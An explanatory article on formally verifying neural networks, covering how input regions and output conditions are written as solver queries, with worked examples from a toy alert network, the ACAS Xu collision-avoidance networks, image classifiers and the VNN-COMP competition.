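# Specifying verification properties for neural networks: input ranges, output conditions and how solvers use them

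## What is a verification property, and what does a solver do with it?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on whole sets of inputs, rather than just the ones tested. A verification property is a claim that every input in a stated region produces an output that meets a stated condition, for example that a collision-warning network never raises an alert about a vehicle that is far away and approaching slowly. A solver is a program that takes the network and the property and either proves the claim or finds an input that violates it.

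### The network as a fixed function

Once training has set its weights, a neural network is a fixed function from input numbers to output numbers, so the same input always gives the same output. One or more hidden layers of neurons sit between the input and the output. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The most common activation function in verification research is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise.

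A toy alert system with three hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs are x1, the distance to another vehicle, and x2, the speed at which the two vehicles are closing, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Its one output is the alert score y, and a score above zero means an alert.

```
z1 = x1 − x2 − 2         h1 = max(0, z1)
z2 = x2 − x1 + 3         h2 = max(0, z2)
z3 = x1 + 2·x2 − 9       h3 = max(0, z3)

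y = −h1 + 3·h2 + h3
```

For a vehicle that is near and closing fast, with x1 = 2 and x2 = 6, the three sums are −6, 7 and 5. The ReLUs turn them into 0, 7 and 5, and the score is 0 + 21 + 5 = 26, which triggers an alert. For a distant, slow vehicle, with x1 = 8 and x2 = 1, the sums are 5, −4 and 1, so h is 5, 0 and 1. The score is −5 + 0 + 1 = −4, which does not trigger an alert.

### The property and its negation

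Suppose the designers want no alert anywhere in the "far and slow" part of the input space. Their property is that whenever x1 lies in [6, 10] and x2 lies in [0, 2], y is at most 0. Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, give the general form:

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))

Here f is the network, P picks out the input region and Q is the output condition. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls P the precondition and Q the postcondition, the older names from program verification. Because the property is an implication, it restricts the output only for inputs in the region. The near, fast vehicle scored 26 but does not break the property, because it lies outside that region.

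A computer cannot work through "for all x" one input at a time, since even a small rectangle holds infinitely many points. The way round this is to look for a failure. An implication fails in only one way, with P true and Q false, so the property is false exactly when some x satisfies

P(x) and not Q(f(x))

The solver receives this as its query. If some input satisfies the query, the solver returns "satisfiable" (SAT). That input is a counterexample because it lies in the region and its output breaks the condition. If no input satisfies the query, the solver returns "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT), and the property is proved. UNSAT is therefore the desired result, even though it sounds negative. The solver also returns UNSAT if a typing mistake in the limits makes the region empty, but then the property holds only because the region contains no inputs.

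Albarghouthi gives a very small example. The "network" is x + 1, and the property is that whenever x is at most 0.1, the output is at most 1. The query is then x ≤ 0.1 and x + 1 > 1. Setting x to 0.1 gives 1.1, so the query is satisfiable and the property is false.

The meaning of Q varies between papers. Li and Li use Q for the outputs the designers want, so the solver gets "not Q". *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it for the outputs that count as a violation, so the solver gets Q unchanged. Specification files in the annual solver competition, VNN-COMP, follow the second convention and define counterexamples, not desired behaviour, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

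For the toy network, the complete query is this list of constraints, all of which must hold at once:

```
6 ≤ x1 ≤ 10
0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2
z1 = x1 − x2 − 2,   z2 = x2 − x1 + 3,   z3 = x1 + 2·x2 − 9
h1 = max(0, z1),    h2 = max(0, z2),    h3 = max(0, z3)
y = −h1 + 3·h2 + h3
y > 0
```

The region appears unchanged, while the condition y ≤ 0 has become y > 0. The point (8, 1) and the corner (6, 2) both satisfy every line except the last. At (6, 2), the sums are 2, −1 and 1 and the score is −1, which is closer to zero than the score at (8, 1). These two evaluations cannot settle whether some other point in the rectangle scores above zero.

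### Why more testing does not settle it

In *Reluplex* (2017), one of the founding papers of neural network verification, Katz, Barrett and colleagues worked on prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Earlier certification work on that system had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but they judged this insufficient to show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

The worry is not far-fetched, because ReLUs can build very narrow spikes. Three of them are enough:

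1000 · [max(0, x − a) − 2·max(0, x − a − 0.001) + max(0, x − a − 0.002)]

This function is zero everywhere except on an interval of width 0.002, where it rises to 1 and returns to 0. A test grid with a spacing of 0.01 will usually miss that interval. SoundnessBench, one of the VNN-COMP benchmarks, similarly contains counterexamples planted so that standard gradient-based searches have trouble finding them.

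Sampling is still a good way to find counterexamples, and many solvers begin with it, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. SobolBox, a 2026 competition entry, samples the input region, refines the most promising points, and answers "unsat" if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Its developer describes those answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 204 such answers and only two incorrect results of any kind from the tool. The answers therefore seem fairly reliable, though a wrong "unsat" usually comes to light only if another solver produces a counterexample.

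### Sound and complete solvers

A sound solver never declares a false property proved. A complete solver settles every query if it has enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. An incomplete solver can still be useful. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competition entry, searches for a counterexample, makes one quick attempt at a proof, and otherwise answers "unknown". It settled 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 main track, where the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164.

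A complete solver may still not finish within a time limit. Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure is sound and complete, but when they checked ten properties of the aircraft networks, it timed out on the only network tested for one property and on four of the 45 networks tested for another.

Their soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program used floating-point numbers, which are rounded, because exact fractions were too slow. The program measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected for it. According to the paper, this raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

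A counterexample is also easier for an outsider to check than an "unsatisfiable" answer. The outsider can run the network on the counterexample, but has nothing similar to check for an "unsatisfiable" answer unless the solver also writes out a proof. The VNN-COMP organisers name such proofs only as a longer-term goal. Their scoring reflects this difficulty. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, and when solvers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

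Rounding errors complicate the checking of counterexamples. Since 2026, the competition has required a counterexample's input to lie exactly in the region. If its output breaks the condition only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the solver keeps its points, but the organisers do not use the result to penalise another solver's "unsat". Earlier editions allowed a tolerance on the constraints themselves, so a proof and a "counterexample" to the same property could in principle both count as correct.

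### Why the question is hard

Only the ReLUs make the query difficult. If the solver fixes each one as on or off, max(0, z) becomes either z or 0, and the query becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves these efficiently. But each ReLU has two states, so n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations. The toy network has eight combinations, while each aircraft network has 300 ReLUs and therefore up to about 2 × 10^90 combinations.

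That figure is an upper bound. In the toy network, z1 + z2 equals 1 for every input, so the first two neurons can never both be off, and two of the eight combinations never occur. Practical solvers rely on ruling out such combinations. They compute bounds on each neuron and split into cases only where they must.

A cleverer algorithm probably couldn't avoid the explosion in every case. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks with linear conditions on inputs and outputs. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a fast algorithm for any of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

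The argument runs through 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle. It consists of true/false variables and a list of clauses, each naming three variables or their negations, and the task is to make at least one entry in every clause true. A small network can express this. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a clause with entries q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. Add up the clauses, and the total reaches the number of clauses only when the assignment solves the puzzle. A solver that could quickly find an input with that total could quickly solve 3-SAT.

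The original proof had holes, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired. One concerned the inputs, which are real numbers and not just 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues had added a piece of network to force each input close to 0 or 1, but for small settings of its parameter every number between 0 and 1 slips through. The replacement,

max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

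is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The other hole was in the claim that a "yes" is quick to check. The natural evidence is the counterexample itself, but nothing in the original argument limited how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange used the on/off pattern of the ReLUs as evidence instead, because a linear program then finishes the check.

The repaired result is stronger than the original in one respect, because it shows that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) even with a single hidden layer, a single output and plain lower and upper limits on each input. Such networks have the same shape as the toy network but are wider. If the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, so the hardness comes from letting the number of ReLUs grow.

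Proving a property means showing that no counterexample exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) notes that the question of whether a property holds for every input is correspondingly called *coNP-complete*, rather than NP-complete. A "no" answer to this question has evidence that can be checked quickly.

In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) asked whether having few inputs or few layers would make verification easier. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of pieces and is linear on each one. With d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of pieces grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d). For a network shaped like the toy one, this bound is n², which grows much more slowly than 2^n. But the exponent rises with every extra input and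 layer, and they show that checking the pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. This result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that 3-SAT has no algorithm substantially faster than exponential.

The search is usually smaller than the worst case, though. In the aircraft experiments, Katz and colleagues' solver never nested its on/off guesses anywhere near 300 deep, and it ruled out large parts of the search space without exploring them.

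## How is a scenario turned into input ranges?

Katz and colleagues experimented on neural networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu tracks one nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft, the ownship, whether to turn. An earlier design stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics hardware, so engineers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Ladner and colleagues report that the ten properties Katz and colleagues checked were still a benchmark in the 2026 competition.

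### The inputs of the aircraft networks

The full system has seven inputs. Two of them are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advisory. The engineers allowed nine values for the time and five for the advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Choosing a network therefore fixes two inputs, and the input region has to cover the other five:

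| Input | Meaning | Operating range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

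An intruder at θ = 0 is straight ahead, and one at π or −π is directly behind. A heading ψ of 0 means both aircraft fly the same way, while π or −π means they fly in opposite directions. Each network produces five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and one each for a weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right turn. The advice is the action with the lowest score.

### From one sentence to five ranges

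Property 1 concerns an intruder that "is distant and is significantly slower than the ownship". The appendix of Katz and colleagues' paper turns those words into three inequalities:

```
ρ ≥ 55,947.691      v_own ≥ 1,145      v_int ≤ 60
```

In everyday units, the intruder is at least 10.6 miles away and flies at no more than 41 miles per hour, while the ownship flies at 780 or faster. The sentence has no condition on the angles θ and ψ, so they keep their full ranges. The missing upper limits on ρ and v_own and the missing lower limit on v_int come from the operating range. The result is a box, a region with one lower and one upper limit for each input.

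These limits are a matter of judgement. An ownship at 900 feet per second and a distant intruder at 300 would also fit the sentence, but they fall outside the limits.

The competition's networks do not take feet and radians directly. Networks usually train better when their inputs have similar sizes, so each value first goes through

scaled value = (original value − offset) / divisor

MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a guide from the company behind MATLAB, lists the offsets and divisors. Applied to property 1, they give:

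| Input | Offset | Divisor | Property 1, physical units | Property 1, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 0.6 to 0.6799 |
| θ | 0 | 2π | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| ψ | 0 | 2π | −π to π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| v_own | 650 | 1,100 | 1,145 to 1,200 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| v_int | 600 | 1,200 | 0 to 60 | −0.5 to −0.45 |

The same scaled limits appear in *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR verification platform. The odd figure of 55,947.691 feet scales to exactly 0.6, and the two speed limits scale to 0.45 and −0.45. Whoever chose these limits probably chose them on the scaled inputs and converted them to physical units afterwards.

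### What a conversion error does

A mistake in the conversion changes the property without causing an error message, because the wrong box is also a valid input region. The easiest mistake is to pick the wrong set of files. MathWorks describes two versions of the networks in circulation, one that accepts physical units and the competition's version, which needs scaled values. If someone gives the competition's version unscaled limits, the query concerns an intruder about a million kilometres away. Scaled limits given to the physical-unit version describe an intruder seven or eight inches away with a negative speed.

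Smaller errors are harder to spot. The tutorial for Vehicle, a language for writing properties in physical units, divides the ownship's speed by 1,200. MathWorks divides it by 1,100, and CAISAR's limits imply the same divisor. Unless the tutorial's copies of the networks use a different scaling, this looks like an error. On property 1, it would turn speeds from 1,145 to 1,200 into scaled values from 0.4125 to 0.4583, which correspond to 1,104 to 1,154 feet per second under the network's scaling. A proof would then leave out five-sixths of the intended speeds. The tutorial's comments also label distances as metres, but the original limits are in feet. The comments don't affect the computation, but a reader who trusts them will overestimate every distance by a factor of 3.3.

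In their paper on the Vehicle language, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the mismatch between real-world quantities and a network's numbers the "embedding gap". They point out that an expert in the problem can check a limit in metres but can't interpret the unitless limits in a solver's query.

### Balls around an image

The inputs of an image classifier are pixels, and a single pixel's range rarely means anything to a person. Researchers therefore usually take one image, x̂, and ask whether small changes to it can alter the classification. The region contains every image x whose pixels all satisfy

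|xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. This is a ball of radius ε if distance means the largest difference in any pixel, although geometrically it is a box. (Other definitions of distance give other shapes.)

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the ball needs trimming. The range for pixel i becomes

max(0, x̂ᵢ − ε) ≤ xᵢ ≤ min(1, x̂ᵢ + ε)

With ε = 0.05, a dark pixel of 0.02 may vary from 0 to 0.07. Without trimming the range at 0, its lower limit would be −0.03, and the solver could return a counterexample with negative brightness, which is not an image. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives sample specifications that include both the ε-ball and the check for valid pixels.

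A ball covers only the images close to one image. The most common way to approximate all the images a network might receive in use is to put a small region around every training image. Cordeiro and colleagues note that training sets contain thousands to hundreds of millions of items, and that an image that falls between the regions remains uncovered.

### When a box is too coarse

A box limits each input separately, so it can't express a relation between inputs. A polytope is a region defined by a list of linear constraints, each of the form a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … ≤ b, which can relate several inputs to each other. A box is the special case in which every constraint involves only one input.

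The toy alert system shows the difference. Suppose its designers want no alert when the other vehicle is at least 4 units away and would need at least five units of time to arrive at its current closing speed. The region is then

```
4 ≤ x1 ≤ 10
0 ≤ x2
5·x2 ≤ x1
```

The smallest box around the polytope has x1 from 4 to 10 and x2 from 0 to 2. That box includes the point (4, 2), which represents a vehicle only two units of time away. At that point the three sums are 0, 1 and −1, so the score is 3 and the network raises an alert, as it probably should. On the polytope the score never rises above −1, so the property is true there but false on the box.

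The extra points in a box can also be physically impossible. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe an aircraft's velocity by its x and y components. If an aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second on a heading between 30° and 60° from the x axis, both components lie between 500 and 1,039. But the box defined by those ranges has corners where the speed is 707 and 1,470. Bak and Tran instead draw a five-sided polygon around the possible velocities, which in this example allows only speeds from 966 to 1,242. The ACAS Xu networks mostly avoid this problem because their inputs are speeds and angles, which can vary independently.

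Polytopes can also be very thin. Bak and Tran write a polytope as all points x = Vα + c with Cα ≤ d, where α is a list of numbers that may be much shorter than x. Brightening a whole image by up to 0.1 takes only one such number, since every pixel x̂ᵢ becomes x̂ᵢ + α, with α between 0 and 0.1. The smallest box around those images lets each pixel brighten by a different amount, so it also includes speckled images that no change of lighting would produce.

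If a property holds on a box that contains the intended region, it also holds on that region. But a counterexample in the box may lie outside the intended region, in which case the property may still hold within it.

### Regions in several pieces

Property 6 allows the intruder to be in any direction except within 0.7 radians (40°) of straight ahead. These directions form one continuous arc around the ownship, but θ jumps from π to −π directly behind the aircraft, so the arc becomes two ranges, from −π to −0.7 and from 0.7 to π. The input region is therefore a union of two boxes. A solver can check each box with a separate query, and the property holds only if both queries are unsatisfiable. A single box around both would also include intruders straight ahead.

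The number of pieces can grow quickly. Ten yes/no inputs, each coded as 0 or 1, have 1,024 combinations. Cordeiro and colleagues say the most common solution is to let each input take any value from 0 to 1. This keeps the query small, but the solver may return a counterexample in which a yes/no input has a value that isn't permitted, such as 0.97.

### Scenarios that nobody can write as formulas

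The condition "the intruder is distant" becomes a limit on one input, but "a stop sign is visible" does not, because a formula over pixels would have to cover stop signs anywhere in the picture, at many sizes and angles and in any light. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that anyone who had such a formula could detect stop signs without machine learning. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same point about correctness in general.

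Xie and colleagues propose using a second network, g, as the missing formula. They call it a specification network. If f drives the car and g detects stop signs, the property becomes

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

and the solver looks for an image on which g answers "yes" and f does anything else. Both networks receive the same pixels, so for the solver they form one larger network.

The value of the proof is then limited by the detector's accuracy. If g misses a stop sign, the property does not constrain f for that image. If g detects a stop sign in random noise, the solver can return that noise as a counterexample. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators could supply reference detectors.

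A specification network can also restrict the region to realistic inputs. Xie and colleagues did this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training data and tends to reproduce unfamiliar inputs badly. An image counts as realistic if the autoencoder's copy differs from it by at most ε. In their experiments with handwritten digits, counterexamples found without this restriction were often random noise, and none looked close to the original data. The two examples they show with the restriction are much more recognisable.

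Their largest network, however, had only three hidden layers of 35 neurons, and they shrank the traffic-sign images to 16 × 16 pixels to keep verification tractable. The added network has its own ReLUs, so the query becomes harder to solve as the detector becomes more capable.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition instead uses a generative model, which produces images from a list of numbers, and joins it to a classifier of handwritten digits. Ladner and colleagues describe the region as a ball around one point in the generative model's input space, which corresponds to a set of realistic variations on one image. The solver handles a simple region but a longer network, because the generative model is now part of it. The proof covers only the variations that the generative model can produce.

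### Preconditions taken from the network itself

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) works in the opposite direction, starting with the desired output and looking for a region on which the network produces it. The tool first runs the network on a data set and records whether each neuron in a chosen layer is on or off, or its exact value, and whether each output is the desired one. A decision-tree algorithm then searches for neuron patterns that predict the desired output. Each pattern that fits only training examples with the desired output becomes a candidate precondition.

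In the toy network, one such pattern is "the second and third neurons are off". The score is then −h1, which is never above zero, so no input with this pattern triggers an alert. Written in terms of the inputs, the pattern is

```
x1 − x2 ≥ 3
x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 9
```

This region is a polytope, although in a deeper network the same kind of pattern generally gives a union of polytopes. The region contains (5, 1), which is too near to fall in the designers' original "far and slow" box, and excludes (8, 1), which is clearly far and slow. The pattern shows where this network is quiet for one particular reason, but the designers still have to decide where it should be quiet.

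The candidates can also be wrong or narrow. In an example with handwritten digits, Gopinath and colleagues found an on/off pattern for the digit 2 that had no exceptions among the training images. On new images, it was right 95% of the time and covered only 18% of the relevant cases. A pattern for the digit 5, based on the neurons' exact values, had no errors and 78% coverage.

Prophecy can pass a pattern to a solver for proof, but the region it proves may be smaller than the one it first tries. The tool starts with a box just large enough to hold the training examples that fit the pattern. If the proof fails, it restricts the layer's values to those of one example, and if that fails too, it restricts the input to a single example. The last attempt always succeeds because the network already handled that input correctly. A user who reads only "proved" could easily mistake this for a result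 about a whole region.

### Empty, small and misplaced regions

A proof covers only its input region, and that region can fail to match the scenario in several ways.

The worst case is an empty region, on which every property is true. Xie and colleagues seem to have run into this. Their solver proved that every traffic-sign classifier they tested gave the right class whenever a detector recognised the sign. They believe the property was true only because the images' low resolution kept the detector from ever recognising a sign. A query with no output condition can check for this, since it is satisfiable only if the region contains at least one input. For a box, this means checking that each lower limit is no higher than its upper limit. For a polytope, it requires a linear program. For a specification network, it requires a full verification query, although finding one image that the detector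 accepts is enough to show that the region isn't empty.

A region can also be far smaller than its description suggests. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* summarises property 6 as requiring "clear of conflict" whenever the aircraft are more than 12,000 feet apart. The actual limits exclude intruders ahead of the ownship, as described above. They also require the intruder's heading to be within 0.005 radians (0.3°) of directly opposite the ownship's, which excludes almost all distant intruders.

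Property 3, which covers an intruder "directly ahead" and approaching, has a similar gap. It limits ψ to values between 3.10 and π, so it includes a heading of 3.12 but excludes −3.12, which is equally close to head-on.

By volume, property 1 covers about one part in 5,000 of a network's operating range and property 3 about one part in 40 million. Volume is a crude measure, since close head-on encounters matter more than their share of the input space suggests, but it shows how little one proof can cover. Larger regions tend to take more computation to verify. Katz and colleagues' solver timed out without an answer on property 7, which spans the entire operating range of one network. They attributed the timeout to the large region and the particular network. Tools have improved since then, and MathWorks proves property 1 on all 45 networks, including the four that the 2017 solver left unsettled.

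Sources sometimes give different ranges for the same property. Katz and colleagues give the intruder's speed in property 4 as 700 to 800 feet per second, while MathWorks' table gives 0 to 400. This may be a slip in the table, but the ranges don't overlap, so a proof for one would not cover the other. Comparing the limits in the solver's file with the original source would catch this kind of mismatch. Another useful check is to convert a few known encounters by hand and see whether they fall inside or outside the limits as expected.

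The choice of networks also matters, because it fixes the two remaining inputs. Katz and colleagues excluded three networks from property 3. These networks handle cases in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least 60 seconds. The competition includes them, and MathWorks finds violations on only those three. "Clear of conflict" may be good advice when the aircraft have that much time, in which case the error is in the property's input region and not in the networks.

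Even a well-chosen region describes only one moment. A second later, the aircraft may have turned, the distances will have changed, and a different network may be in use. Bak and Tran analysed whole encounters, assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. They still found cases in which the aircraft collided when using the original networks. Proofs about separate regions could not have ruled out these collisions, because they don't cover how the aircraft move from one second to the next.

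A larger proof can both supply that link and determine the right region. Daggitt and colleagues do this for a simulated car on a road 6 metres wide, with a sensor that is off by at most 0.25 metres. While the car is on the road, it is at most 3 metres from the centre, so every reading is within 3.25 metres of the centre. They therefore prove the network's property for every pair of current and previous readings in that region. A separate proof then shows, step by step, that if the wind never shifts by more than a set amount, a controller with this property keeps the car on the road, so the next reading is also in the region.

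For systems without such a proof, a check during operation can at least detect when the inputs leave the permitted range. MathWorks includes such a check in its ACAS Xu simulation, but it compares the inputs with the system's operating range, most of which lies outside the small boxes of properties such as 1 and 3.

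## How is the required behaviour written as an output condition?

An output condition consists of linear inequalities on the network's scores, combined with "and" and "or". Negating the condition for the solver's query swaps "and" with "or", so "all of these hold" becomes "at least one of these fails". A short requirement can therefore give the solver many separate cases.

### The first three aircraft properties

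The ACAS Xu networks advise the action with the lowest score, so a high score counts against an action. Property 1 concerns a distant, much slower intruder and limits the score for "clear of conflict":

y_clear ≤ 1500

The negation is a single inequality, y_clear > 1500.

Property 2 has the same input region. It requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five options. At least one of the other four scores must therefore be higher, and the property fails if none is:

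```
y_clear ≥ y_weak_left     and   y_clear ≥ y_weak_right   and
y_clear ≥ y_strong_left   and   y_clear ≥ y_strong_right
```

Property 3 requires that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Its violation is the same list of inequalities with every ≥ changed to ≤. All three violations are conjunctions (inequalities that must all hold at once), so each property needs only one query per network.

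A network could satisfy properties 1 and 2 and still advise a strong turn when the other aircraft is distant and slow, although a pilot would expect "clear of conflict". In the 2017 experiments, 35 of the 36 networks tested violated property 2. The researchers accepted this because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice.

The direction of the scores is easy to get wrong because most classifiers choose the highest score, while here the lowest is chosen. Someone who overlooked this when writing property 3 would forbid "clear of conflict" from scoring highest, and the solver would check that different property without reporting an error. The choice of inequality also determines how ties are treated. With ≤ in the query, a tie between "clear of conflict" and another advisory for the lowest score counts as a violation, even if the aircraft's software would break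 the tie in favour of a turn.

### Violations with several cases

Property 5 requires "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. "Strong right" must have the lowest score, so the property fails if any of the other four scores is lower. As with the two boxes of property 6, the user can send a separate query for each case, which here means one for each of the other four actions. The user can also send a single query containing an "or", which the solver splits into cases.

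The common forms compare as follows, for a network with n scores:

| Requirement | As a formula | Violation | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score stays below a threshold | yᵢ ≤ c | yᵢ > c | 1 |
| Class t scores highest | y_t > yⱼ for every other j | yⱼ ≥ y_t for some j | n − 1 |
| Action k is never chosen (lowest score wins) | yⱼ < y_k for some other j | y_k ≤ yⱼ for every j | 1 |
| The scores stay in a safe set | all m inequalities aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ hold | aᵢ·y > bᵢ for some i | m |
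| The scores stay out of an unsafe set | at least one of the m inequalities fails | all m hold | 1 |

In the last two rows, the set is a polytope in the space of scores, and aᵢ·y is a weighted sum of them.

Some requirements combine "and" with "or". Property 8 allows either "weak left" or "clear of conflict", so it fails when neither has the lowest score. The literal form of this failure condition is "one of four scores is lower than weak left, and one of four scores is lower than clear of conflict", which expands to 16 combinations. But if neither permitted action has the lowest score, one of the other three actions must score below both, so three cases with two inequalities each are enough.

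A condition can also contain its own "if". Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *DNNV*, a tool that translates properties for different solvers, give an example from a clothing classifier: if the network calls an image a coat, then "pullover" must score at least as high as "sneaker". The network violates this property when coat scores highest and pullover scores below sneaker, which is a single conjunction even though the property sounds more complicated than "coat scores highest".

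### Ten classes as nine margins

Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits receives an image of a 7, and the property requires the answer "7" throughout a small ball around it. A margin is the true class's score minus another class's score, f_true − f_other. With ten classes there are nine margins. The scores below are invented:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
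| Score | −2.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | −0.5 | −1.3 | −4.0 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Margin of 7 | 10.2 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 12.1 | – | 6.5 | 1.7 |

All nine margins are positive, so the network classifies this image correctly. The property requires them to stay positive for every image in the ball. An image in the ball is a counterexample if even one margin is zero or below. The network is most likely to mistake this image for a 9, because that margin is the smallest at the centre. But a larger margin may reach zero even if this one doesn't, because scores can change at different rates across the ball.

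Margins cost the solver no extra neurons. Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values h plus a constant, fⱼ = wⱼ·h + bⱼ, so

f₇ − f₉ = (w₇ − w₉)·h + (b₇ − b₉)

A margin output has the same form as an ordinary output, so replacing the ten score outputs with nine margin outputs only changes the numbers in the final layer.

### Turning the condition into layers

A few more layers can turn the whole condition into one number that is positive when the condition holds, so the solver only has to check whether that number is always positive. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) credits this step to Bunel and colleagues (2018), who brought several earlier solvers into one framework. The method works for any combination of linear inequalities with "and" and "or". The search can stop as soon as it proves a lower limit above zero for the output or finds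 an input that makes the output negative.

For a single inequality, the change is trivial. The toy alert system must keep y at or below zero, so its new output is −y, which is h1 − 3·h2 − h3. (Here zero is also acceptable, because the property allows a score of exactly zero.)

For several inequalities, "and" becomes a minimum and "or" becomes a maximum. All nine margins are positive exactly when the smallest is, and at least one of several numbers is positive exactly when the largest is. Networks can compute both with ReLUs. For two outputs a and b,

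max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b)

If a is larger, the ReLU adds the difference and the result is a. Otherwise it adds nothing and the result is b. One complication is that b itself may be negative, and a ReLU would turn it into zero on the way to the next layer. Two ReLUs solve this by carrying the positive and negative parts separately:

```
r1 = max(0, a − b)
r2 = max(0, b)
r3 = max(0, −b)

max(a, b) = r1 + r2 − r3
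```

With a = −1 and b = −3, the three values are 2, 0 and 3, and the result is −1. The minimum follows from min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b). Comparing nine margins takes eight such steps, which fit into four rounds, like a knockout tournament.

### DNNV's version: one network per case

DNNV uses a shallower construction. It negates the property, expands the result into a list of conjunctions, and builds a separate network for each one. DNNV's *Property Reduction* page illustrates this with DroNet, a network that steers a small drone from camera images. If the predicted probability of a collision, P, is at most 0.1, then the steering angle S must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead. The violation has two cases:

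```
P ≤ 0.1 and S < −5
P ≤ 0.1 and S > 5
```

For the first case, DNNV adds one ReLU per inequality and sums them:

s = max(0, P − 0.1) + max(0, S + 5)

Each term is zero if its inequality holds and positive if it fails, so s is zero only when both inequalities hold. The new property is that s is always greater than zero. A sharp turn with P = 0.05 and S = −7 gives s = 0, which violates the property, while a gentle turn with S = −3 gives s = 2. The original property holds if both networks satisfy the new one.

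When P is low, s would also be zero at exactly S = −5, which the property permits. DNNV avoids this by replacing S < −5 with "S is at most the largest representable number below −5". The distinction between permitted and violating outputs is narrow, because s is never negative and equals exactly zero at every violation. A minimum of margins falls further below zero as the violation gets worse, which probably makes it less sensitive to rounding.

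The benefit is that a solver only has to support one kind of property. Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks and 13 solvers, giving 223 pairs that could in principle work together. DNNV raised the number of pairs that worked from 68 to 166, though part of the gain came from its other features, such as converting files and simplifying networks. These figures count whether a solver can run on a benchmark, not how many properties it settles.

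### Conditions on confidence

A classifier's scores are usually turned into percentages by the softmax function:

confidence in class t = 100 · e^(y_t) / (e^(y₁) + … + e^(y_m))

Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, argue that a property should be able to refer to the network's confidence. In one example, a network recognises a horse with 86% confidence but classifies a slightly altered image as a deer with only 24%. Under the ordinary property this is a failure, but it may not matter to a designer whose system ignores answers below 80% confidence.

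Their grammar, a set of rules for building conditions, allows linear inequalities on the scores, limits on the confidence in a class, and any combination of these with "and" and "or". It covers several useful requirements:

- *Relaxed robustness* tolerates a wrong class if the network's confidence in it is below a threshold.
- *Strong robustness* requires the right class and also a minimum confidence in it.
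- *Smoothness* limits how far the confidence may move from its value on the original image.
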